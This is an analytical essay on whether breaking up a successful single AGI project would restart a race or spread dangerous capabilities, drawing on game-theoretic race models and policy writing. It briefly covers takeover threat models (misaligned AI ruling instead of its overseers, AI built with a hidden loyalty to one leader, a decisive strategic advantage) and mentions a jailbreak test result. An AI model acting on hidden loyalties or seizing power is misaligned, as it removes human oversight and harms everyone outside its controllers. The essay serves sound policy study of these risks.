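# Would Dissolving a Successful AGI Project Restart a Race or Spread Dangerous Capabilities?

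## What a single AGI project is and the ways it could end

A single AGI project is one national or international body with a legal or practical monopoly on developing the most capable AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by the research group Forethought, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work humans can do, at lower cost. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a much less demanding definition, under which an AGI need only equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, at any price. The cost condition matters because an owner could not replace a country's workforce with AI workers that cost ten times a human salary.

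Controlling such a project would largely mean controlling its weights and compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. A thief can steal weights over a network but cannot take a data centre that way. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. He also noted that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies in the world, so a few governments acting together could plausibly enforce a monopoly by deciding who gets chips.

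Some proposals for a single AGI project are national and others are international. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one institution sole permission to develop advanced AI. Its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else but would not restrict narrow AI models. In the United States, a congressional advisory commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, outlined how the US government might do this without nationalising any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the President direct scarce materials and services towards national defence, and a government project that took most of the available computing power would leave nobody else able to train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether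 the Act allows this. MacAskill's version is a US-led coalition of democracies whose members ban frontier training outside the project.

No such project exists as of December 2026, so any claim about how one would end is about a hypothetical project. Several companies compete at the frontier, and models with downloadable weights trail the best ones by some months. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with the companies and other groups, but it has neither statutory authority nor a budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). At the end of October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still urging the government to take the companies over, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). In November, one of them, Anthropic, went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

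### The dangers a monopoly would reduce, and the one it would create

Most of these proposals start from fear of a race, in which developers cut back on safety so that nobody overtakes them. Belfield argues that shareholders, rivals and finite cash push companies to release systems quickly, and that companies do not bear most of the harm an accident would do to other people. A monopolist could stop because it would have no rivals to overtake it. MacAskill thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time, when AI is improving fastest, could be hugely valuable.

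Another worry is that a model's weights could be stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites work by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. In *The Project*, which argues for a government-led effort, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner says that private firms have weak security and that competition stops them from putting safety first. Stolen weights would lead to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, whether or not they compete. For example, a terrorist cell with a copy of a model that can help design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it weren't racing anyone. A single gatekeeper that controlled access to the model could refuse to serve the cell.

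*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, argues that a monopoly would do less to reduce racing and improve security than it first appears. Regulation could temper a race between several Western developers, and competition also gives companies reasons to expose each other's failures and to look responsible. Merging the Western projects might prompt China to speed up its own. A single large project would give attackers fewer security systems to breach, but it would also be a more tempting target, so they might try earlier and harder. Hadshar and colleagues think centralization would probably make it harder for less capable thieves to steal the model weights, but they are less sure it would stop China.

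Despite these gains, a monopoly creates the danger of rule by the person or group who controls the project when it succeeds. When there are several developers, each has competitors who understand the technology well enough to notice wrongdoing and have a strong incentive to publicise it. Competition also pushes each developer to sell its best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also be closer to the government that sponsors it, leaving fewer independent centres of power, and its staff could more easily build an AI with a hidden loyalty to one leader. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but these would only be policy, and a later leadership could drop them without losing customers.

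This argument uses "misuse" in two senses. Centralization reduces misuse by outsiders, but when Belfield compares private, national and US-led allied projects, he means misuse by the people who run the AI. He ranks the national project worst on misuse and best on security. He makes clear that the ranking is his own judgement, but it reflects a tradeoff, since the security measures that keep thieves out also exclude most of the people who might have objected.

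Forethought's researchers have not settled on one answer. In 2024 Hadshar and colleagues guessed that centralizing Western development would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they stressed their uncertainty. In 2026 MacAskill tentatively favoured an international project over the alternatives, though concentration of power was among his main hesitations. The two positions are compatible, since a coalition that no single country fully controls differs from a single American project. Both depend on how much power a successful project would have.

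### What success would mean

In the argument about dissolution, success means a lead in capability so large that whoever holds the AGI decides what happens next. Building AGI is not enough by itself to make the project's ending a hard question. If a foreign rival were three months behind, the holder would have a valuable product and a short head start.

*AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) describes how such a lead could arise. By default, the project's governing board has the final say over whom the AGI obeys, including over later changes to the principles it follows, so the board controls the AGI and every system that comes after it. AGI can do AI research, since that is economically useful work, so the project can have large numbers of copies design their successors. If this loop runs fast enough and for long enough (an "intelligence explosion"), it soon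 produces superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

With superintelligence, the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army in very little time, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

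MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and they published it as work in progress from a line of research they do not plan to pursue. It could happen only under several conditions. The developers must have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend; otherwise the AI would rule instead of the board. Progress must be fast and sustained, and the project must be able to continue without outsiders such as foreign chip suppliers. Other countries must also fail to stop it. They could threaten war or withhold components for making chips until the leading country shared the weights. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can intervene with military force.

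The first part of the mechanism no longer looks far-fetched. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. They add that some people they follow think AI could train a more powerful successor on its own as early as the summer of 2027. They also mention similar, if less alarming, evidence from OpenAI. Competition between companies that are both speeding up makes a runaway lead less likely. But a single project would have deliberately removed its nearest competitors, so it would be more exposed to the world-government outcome than any present company is.

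Hadshar and colleagues had already argued that rules could prevent a decisive advantage. They suggested outside oversight, cheap access to models close to the best, and a duty to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective compute. They thought such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels. But the duty to sell weights would not help under a true monopoly, because there would be no rivals to buy them.

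### Six endings

Planners have thought much harder about starting such a project than about ending it. Hastings-Woodhouse advises the leaders of a US project to plan for the end-state from the beginning, but mainly with hostile states in mind. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that exit from a treaty restricting AI has also received little attention. If a project succeeds and its AI does roughly what the holder wants, the project could then end, or fail to end, in six ways.

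The holder could dissolve the project, which means splitting it into independent developers that each hold its capability. For example, three successor companies could each leave with a copy of the weights and a third of the engineers and data centres. MacAskill's draft treaty would let members pass the project's intellectual property to "a private company or companies", and passing it to several companies would come close to dissolution.

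Or the holder could publish the weights. Anyone with enough compute could then run the model, and nobody could call the copies back.

Selling access is more cautious. Customers send requests to the model through an API, an interface to machines the project still owns, and the project can refuse a request or close an account. A licence gives up more control because the buyer gets a copy of the model, subject to conditions. Hadshar and colleagues' rule about selling older weights would work this way. Publication, licences and paid access are all forms of opening, which means making the capability available outside the project.

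Transferring the project to a wider governing body would leave the machines where they are but change who controls them. Intelsat, the US-led international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, went through a similar change. It started under interim rules, and its members negotiated permanent ones that took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. It was privatised in 2001 after years of growing competition.

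The project could also shrink to its safety functions, keeping a narrow task such as detecting prohibited training and giving up the rest. For example, Hadshar and colleagues suggest a central body whose approval companies would need before training a significantly more capable model. They also suggest a central project that does the initial large-scale training and safety tests, while private companies adapt and sell the models. That project would not have shrunk much, because it would still hold the most powerful models in the world.

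Finally, nothing might change. The holder keeps the project, perhaps without ever deciding to, by extending an interim arrangement one more time.

These endings can spread two separate things, control and capability. Control is the power to decide what the most capable AI does and what its owners build next. Capability is the power to do what that AI makes possible. A handover is any transfer of control from the project's holders to a wider set of people or institutions, and it can happen with or without a spread of capability.

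| Ending | Who has control afterwards | Who has the capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Several developers, each for itself | Those developers |
| Published weights | Each user over their own copy; the holder over the next model | Anyone with enough compute |
| Paid or licensed access | Mostly the holder | Customers, on the holder's terms |
| Wider governing body | More governments or people | The project, as before |
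| Safety functions only | Whoever takes over development, subject to checks from the centre | Whoever takes over development |
| No change | The holder | The holder |

Publication is the easiest ending to misread, because it may be less generous than it looks. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of collective ownership in AI, explains that if a developer publishes weights but keeps the training data secret and alone has the compute to train such a model, other people can use the finished model but cannot contest how it was made or produce the next one. If a single AGI project published its model this way, anyone could run it, but only the project's holder could train its successor.

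Fears about a race and proliferation are mostly about capability, and the fear of dictatorship is mostly about control. Widening the governing body spreads control without giving anyone a new copy of the technology. Selling access largely spreads capability while leaving control where it is. A break-up spreads both, so critics object that it would bring back the dangers the project was meant to prevent.

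The two are not fully separate. MacAskill and Hadshar mention that a project might give its weights to political leaders, which would hand over both in a single file. A country with its own copy of a superintelligent model also has some influence over world affairs, even without a seat on the board. A seat on the board matters only while the people running the data centres carry out the board's votes. Hadshar and colleagues asked what would concretely stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

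## The argument against dissolving the project, premise by premise

The objection that a break-up would bring back the old dangers gives a holder a respectable reason to refuse one. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Centralizing development lowered the risk of a race and the risk of misuse by outsiders.
2. The causes of those risks are still there after the project succeeds.
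3. Dissolution would remove the barrier against them.
4. No other barrier would be adequate.
5. The resulting harm would be worse than the harm of letting the monopoly continue.

Therefore, the holder should not dissolve the project.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. Suppose the project is about to split into three companies. If the monopoly never reduced any risk, the split gives up no protection. If AI has by then produced cheap defences against engineered pathogens, and safe systems take no longer to build than unsafe ones, there is little left to protect against. If governments rather than the project control the supply of chips, they can keep refusing chips to everyone else after the split. If a licensing agency can make the three companies behave, nobody needs a monopoly for that. And even if the split would restart a dangerous race, the monopoly's holder might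 be a dictator whose rule is worse than the race.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33%. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe could still be reason enough to wait before dissolving the project, but the person making the argument would have to argue from expected harm and could not treat the matter as settled.

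Each premise needs different evidence. Nobody can observe what the risks would have been without centralization, so people would have to compare how developers behave under more and less competition, with some help from formal models of races. It is easier to check whether the causes of those risks are still present when dissolution is being considered. Researchers could measure how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work, and test whether a small group with the model could still do mass harm. What dissolution would remove depends on who legally and physically controls the chips, weights and staff. The best evidence on whether anything else could replace the monopoly would be a track record of licensing and inspections on weaker systems, before anyone relied on them for AGI. Weighing the two harms is the hardest part, because nobody has good probabilities for either, and the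 alternative to dissolving now may be dissolving in five years rather than never.

### Did centralization lower the risks?

Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought examined something close to the first premise when they compared one Western project with several. A single project would probably reduce racing within the West, though teams inside it could still race each other.

Racing with China is harder to predict because it depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead, so a project that sped up American development by pooling all the chips could reduce racing later. Several things could offset that benefit. A big project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had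 justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was. Hadshar and colleagues' best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

On security, they point out that a larger organisation has more of some weak points, such as staff and buildings, so a project much bigger than the companies it replaced could give thieves more ways in. They also see no reason why the US government couldn't protect several companies as well as it protects one, or require them to protect themselves, though they add that they aren't security experts.

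For a Western project, this reasoning supports only a weak version of the first premise. A worldwide project would do more to prevent a race because there would be no outside rival to provoke, but it would also concentrate more power.

More recent evidence is mixed. Hadshar and colleagues would view centralization more favorably if China lacked the chips to speed up in response. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic described the American lead in models as "at least several months", which is short given such an advantage in chips. It blames distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, and loopholes in export controls.

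The evidence on misuse supports centralization more strongly, since a terrorist needs only one careless developer. Anthropic cites tests by a US government centre in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests compared developers in different countries, and a regulator might be able to hold several Western companies to the better standard.

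Hadshar and colleagues oppose centralization mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. They judge the monopoly to be worse than what it prevents, but it could still prevent quite a lot. Their judgement also depends on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, and they say they haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who thought an AI takeover much more likely could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project. Hadshar and colleagues also think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of developers, so a holder can't defend an unaccountable project by pointing to the merits of a well-designed one.

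If the first premise is false, the case for keeping the monopoly fails, because the monopoly never provided the protection its holder would be trying to preserve. A defender could argue instead that the project provoked China before it succeeded but is now the only thing preventing a race. That could be true, but it is a new prediction, and the project's record would no longer be evidence for it.

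A break-up also might not last. If training costs rise so high that the market has room for only one developer, the successors would merge or all but one would drop out. Hadshar and colleagues doubt that costs will have this effect. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue evenly and both make money, and antitrust law discourages monopolies anyway.

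### "Then what?"

The argument assumes that the holder can keep its monopoly. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, challenged supporters of a race to AGI to explain what they would do after winning it. In Gwern's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Its success proves that AGI is possible and gives everyone something to steal or imitate, so China declares an emergency and starts racing in earnest. The United States now has millions of AGIs and perhaps a year to use them.

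Gwern considers four options for the US. It could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking them, get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share or license the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese AGIs arrive. A lead therefore ends unless the leader suppresses its rivals, buys them off or joins them, so winning the race is not a plan by itself. Gwern expects governments to avoid the choice and pick some easier stopgap.

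A holder might hope that the AGIs will think of something better. Gwern calls this unserious, because asking them won't help if the holder has already refused to carry out the only plans that would work. Gwern's example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders should have asked what came next once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious atomic bomb projects. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to bomb Moscow immediately. In theory that could have preserved the American monopoly on the bomb, but the United States was never going to do it.

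Gwern was arguing against starting a race, but a holder who has won one and refuses to dissolve the project faces the same question. Other countries will still want AGI, so the holder keeps its monopoly only as long as it can stop them from building AGI or persuade them not to. Each way of doing this weakens the case against dissolution.

If the holder relies on coercion, it must deny chips to other countries, sabotage their projects or threaten them for as long as anyone else wants an AGI, and the task gets bigger every year. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year. If that continued, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in five years, and the holder would have to police universities and mid-sized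 companies as well as great powers. When the holder claims that dissolution would do more harm than keeping the monopoly, it should count all this coercion, and any war it caused, among the monopoly's harms.

The holder could instead rely on agreement, with other countries accepting the monopoly in return for benefits or influence. But an agreement like that needs inspectors who can find a secret project anywhere in the world, and such inspectors might also be able to supervise three licensed companies. This casts doubt on the premise that only a monopoly would work, though not decisively, because a total ban is easier to enforce than a rule about care. Under a ban, any large training run outside the project is a violation, whereas with licensed companies the inspectors must judge whether each one was careful enough. The holder would still have to explain why inspection could enforce a ban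 but not a licensing system.

If the holder does neither, rivals catch up and there is no monopoly left to dissolve.

Gwern's examples assume that rivals remain dangerous. With the kind of decisive advantage that MacAskill and Hadshar describe, the holder could easily coerce them. Amodei also thought that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, though he found it unclear whether the lead would last. Such an advantage would answer the question of what to do after winning, but only by giving its holder power that nobody can resist, which is the main harm of continued monopoly.

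Gwern also asks who "you" refers to in these plans. The people who design an exit may no longer be in charge when it is due, and their successors might not carry it out.

### Letting a coalition of democracies win first

Amodei does have a plan for what happens after the lead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering to share the benefits with any country that supported it. More countries would join, until even the adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

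The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calls the race to AGI a suicide race. He thinks both sides would lose, unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He would have each country allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and hold back AGI until its developers can offer numerical safety guarantees. Jet engine makers already have to guarantee a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark expects the US and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then jointly impose them on everyone else.

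So Tegmark's plan also ends in coercion, although in his plan two great powers coerce weaker countries. It depends on leaders sharing his view of the danger. A president who thought loss of control was unlikely and Chinese dominance was intolerable might reasonably prefer to take the risk.

Tegmark's criticism weakens one argument against dissolving the project and strengthens another. If the project reached AGI by provoking a race with China, its holder can hardly claim that centralization made racing less likely. But if AGI is as hard to control as Tegmark believes, a holder who has controlled it once should be very reluctant to let three successors try to build something smarter in a hurry.

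Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), replies that stopping, or even slowing down much, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to stop them. He thinks democracies can deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. Anthropic similarly wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race pushes companies to skip safety tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate, and that talks with China about safety would go best from a position of strength.

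Both sides think a close race is dangerous. They disagree about whether trying to gain a lead would work or just make the rival speed up. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, since chip controls have left China far behind in computing power but much less far behind in models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures.

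Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) comes closer to answering Gwern. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips among themselves and deny them to outsiders, giving outsiders a steadily stronger incentive to join. Ideally the whole world would join, but the coalition would "contain and outcompete" any regimes that refused.

It is unclear how long the suppression could last. Amodei doubts that denying chips can delay China by more than a few years, since China will eventually make its own. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, while the company expects an ongoing contest. Both concede much of Gwern's point. The coalition will have to defend its lead indefinitely unless that lead becomes self-reinforcing or its adversaries join. The coalition's members could also become dangerous. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second only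 to the Chinese Communist Party among those he fears might misuse it to seize power, and he wants legal limits on what they can do with it at home.

Unlike a single project, his plan would let several companies compete inside the coalition and use law and industry standards to keep their race in check. If that works, preventing a race among friendly developers does not require a monopoly. The holder of a single project could divide it among companies within the coalition while governments kept refusing chips to everyone outside. Outsiders would still catch up eventually, but they would do so whether or not the holder broke up the project.

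## Whether breaking up the project would restart a race

A break-up would replace one developer with several, but they would not necessarily race. Airlines compete fiercely and still inspect their engines, because a crash would cost an airline far more than it could earn by skipping inspections. The successors to an AGI project would cut back on safety to stay ahead only if each stood to gain more from the extra speed than it would lose through its own recklessness.

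### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

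Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because it loses *e* whenever someone else has a working AI. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by 0.01. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they choose total safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

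When µ and *e* are both 1, a single team takes every precaution, so the chance of disaster is 0%. The chance rises to 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The five teams have each settled at a safety level of 0.2. If one of them lowers its level by another 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to its expected value. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and the extra 0.01 of risk in that case subtracts 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so it gains nothing from the cut. With only two teams at the same level, the cut would subtract 0.005, so both would restore precautions until they reached 0.5. Extra teams therefore encourage cutting corners by making each team's carelessness less likely to matter, not by increasing the reward.

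Hostility and information matter too. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins. It keeps just enough speed to make competing not worth the risk for the runner-up, which leaves it with a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With µ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *e* = 1, teams know nothing | *e* = 1, teams know everything | *e* = 0.5, teams know nothing | *e* = 0.5, teams know everything |
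|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

This seems to count against a break-up. If three companies leave the project with the same weights and similar staff, none has a lead, and without a lead the safety level is zero. Armstrong and colleagues briefly considered dividing teams, but thought it would help only in very specific situations and would require the separated teams to forget each other's capabilities. Engineers who had recently worked together would still remember what the other teams could do.

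However, the result assumes that a tiny edge decides the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that nobody knows exactly which steps lead to a major breakthrough, so a team that does slightly more than its rival can't count on winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, includes such uncertainty in its formulas. If two rivals are level and only one races, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to 54% when it is 1. Both figures use the paper's assumed level of corner-cutting.

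Knowing a rival well can also reduce the pressure to race. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager (2024) notes that an actor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Former colleagues would be less likely to overestimate each other, at least in the first year.

### What changes once AGI exists

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the game ends when one team wins. After a break-up, a team has already won, and each successor has AGI. The successors could still compete for superintelligence, military superiority, or the energy and chips they all need. How hard they compete should depend on how much better it is to come first than second.

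RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

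Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, each prefers caution as long as it expects caution from the other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it bears the loss of 20 either way, so fear alone can start a race that neither side wants.

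For successors that already have AGI, the gap between first and second place might be much smaller. If *B* rose to 80, the gain from accelerating would fall to 4. But if they were racing to build superintelligence that could disarm everyone else, the gap would be larger than it ever was in the race to AGI. So the reason to fear the project's monopoly is also a reason to fear a race among its successors. If no decisive lead is possible, breaking up the project is less dangerous but also less urgent.

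In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They stay cautious for longer when caution brings large benefits in the meantime, the breakthrough is probably far off and each country can detect when the other speeds up. Companies already selling AGI services would have a good income to protect. Abraham and colleagues assume two identical countries that agree about the risks. Their game also ends when AGI arrives, so it applies to the successors only if some later breakthrough plays the role that AGI plays in the model.

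The timing of the break-up may matter as much as the prize. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It falls to 6% if three labs follow a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts, and the comparison between the cases is more informative than any single number.

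Gan assumes that the danger ends when the period does, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If so, dissolving the project afterwards would not restart anything very dangerous. A project that dissolved on the day it reached AGI might do so before the period ended, and the scenario puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race. This is a decent argument for a short delay, but it gives a holder no reason to wait for decades.

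Gan also assumes that each added lab has its own full supply of computing power, whereas a break-up would divide one supply among the successors. That might slow them down, but Gan reports that a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to devote a larger share of it to speed.

### Giving every successor the same safety methods

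The project could give all its successors the same safety methods. If one company instead left with the best safety researchers and kept their work secret, the other companies would be more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a year of learning would reduce the danger at any given level of capability by 64% for the leader but only 40% for the follower.

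Secrecy could also make the careful company race harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer who believes its own AI is safer than a rival's has an extra reason to finish first. If every successor has the same methods and knows that the others do too, this motive largely disappears, though they could still disagree about who would use the technology well.

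Shared methods would not stop the race, though, because developers can respond to safer methods by moving faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that the total danger can even rise. In one of its examples, with fairly low hostility, neither rival deploys its most powerful technology if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. Reducing the risk from 21% to just under 17% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help, so successors with methods that nearly eliminate the danger would not face this problem.

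In Gan's model, sharing discoveries about capability removes the race. If every lab publishes each discovery immediately, none can get ahead, and all of them work at the same frontier. Each lab's research then adds to the danger of everyone's AI, so each has reason to consider the whole danger instead of a third of it. The labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A break-up agreement could require the successors to share their discoveries this way, which would leave them competing on products and prices. In practice they might publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. The three companies would also have separate owners but something close to a single research programme, so the break-up would spread control less than it appeared to.

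Present arrangements do nothing like this. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

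### Whether level rivals are safer

According to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, a race is most dangerous when the rivals are level, but later work often suggests otherwise. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one when hostility is high and the laggard is capable enough to win by cutting corners. A laggard with no chance gives up and a level rival can be more patient, so the danger comes from a rival just far enough behind that it must gamble to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. People playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

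*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains how evenly matched rivals could hold back without any agreement. In its model, two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would ruin both becomes possible when capability gets ahead of safety. The firms pause to let safety catch up when the risk is high and race when it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist. A project's success could therefore encourage its successors to race by making AI look safe. That race does less harm if AI is in fact safe, and the worst case is that the successors race because they are overconfident about safety.

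The models give different results partly because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other. Companies with customers release products, watch their rivals and change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to conditions after a break-up. But restraint in their model depends on rivals noticing when a firm speeds up. It is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A holder planning a break-up would therefore do well to split the project evenly and require each successor to disclose what its unreleased systems can do.

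### Trading discoveries for restraint

The holder could also stay ahead and share knowledge with others in return for their not racing. Stafford and Trager model two states that accumulate knowledge about AI. In each round a state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the game. The leader can share some of its knowledge after each round.

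Under this bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. The leader has already tested that technology, so there are fewer accidents.

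Whether the bargain holds depends on how far the laggard is behind and how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, because the laggard either gives up or accepts the bargain. If they are worth more, a laggard will do research however far behind it is, and the bargain may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides keep the bargain. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears losing. Raising the stakes can make cooperation easier, since a leader with more to lose will share even with a fairly distant rival. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

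This is mostly discouraging for a project that has just succeeded. The model ends at transformative AI, so it applies only if outsiders might still reach a further breakthrough first. A project with a decisive lead has little to fear from outsiders, and so little reason to share except to prevent their accidents. AGI would also make ordinary discoveries extremely valuable, which moves the model towards the range where no deal survives. Breaking the project into equal parts removes the lead, so no successor has anything to offer the others for stepping aside. The bargain suits a project whose rivals are a moderate distance behind. Such a project could, for example, share drug designs and an older model with countries that agreed not to train anything stronger.

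Whether the deal lasts also depends on whether the leader shares money or knowledge. If it sent only money, its lead would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard who foresaw this would race before then, and a leader who foresaw that would stop paying even earlier, so in some cases the deal would collapse before any payment was made. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. A country offered a share of AGI's profits should therefore ask what it could still do in ten years if the money stopped.

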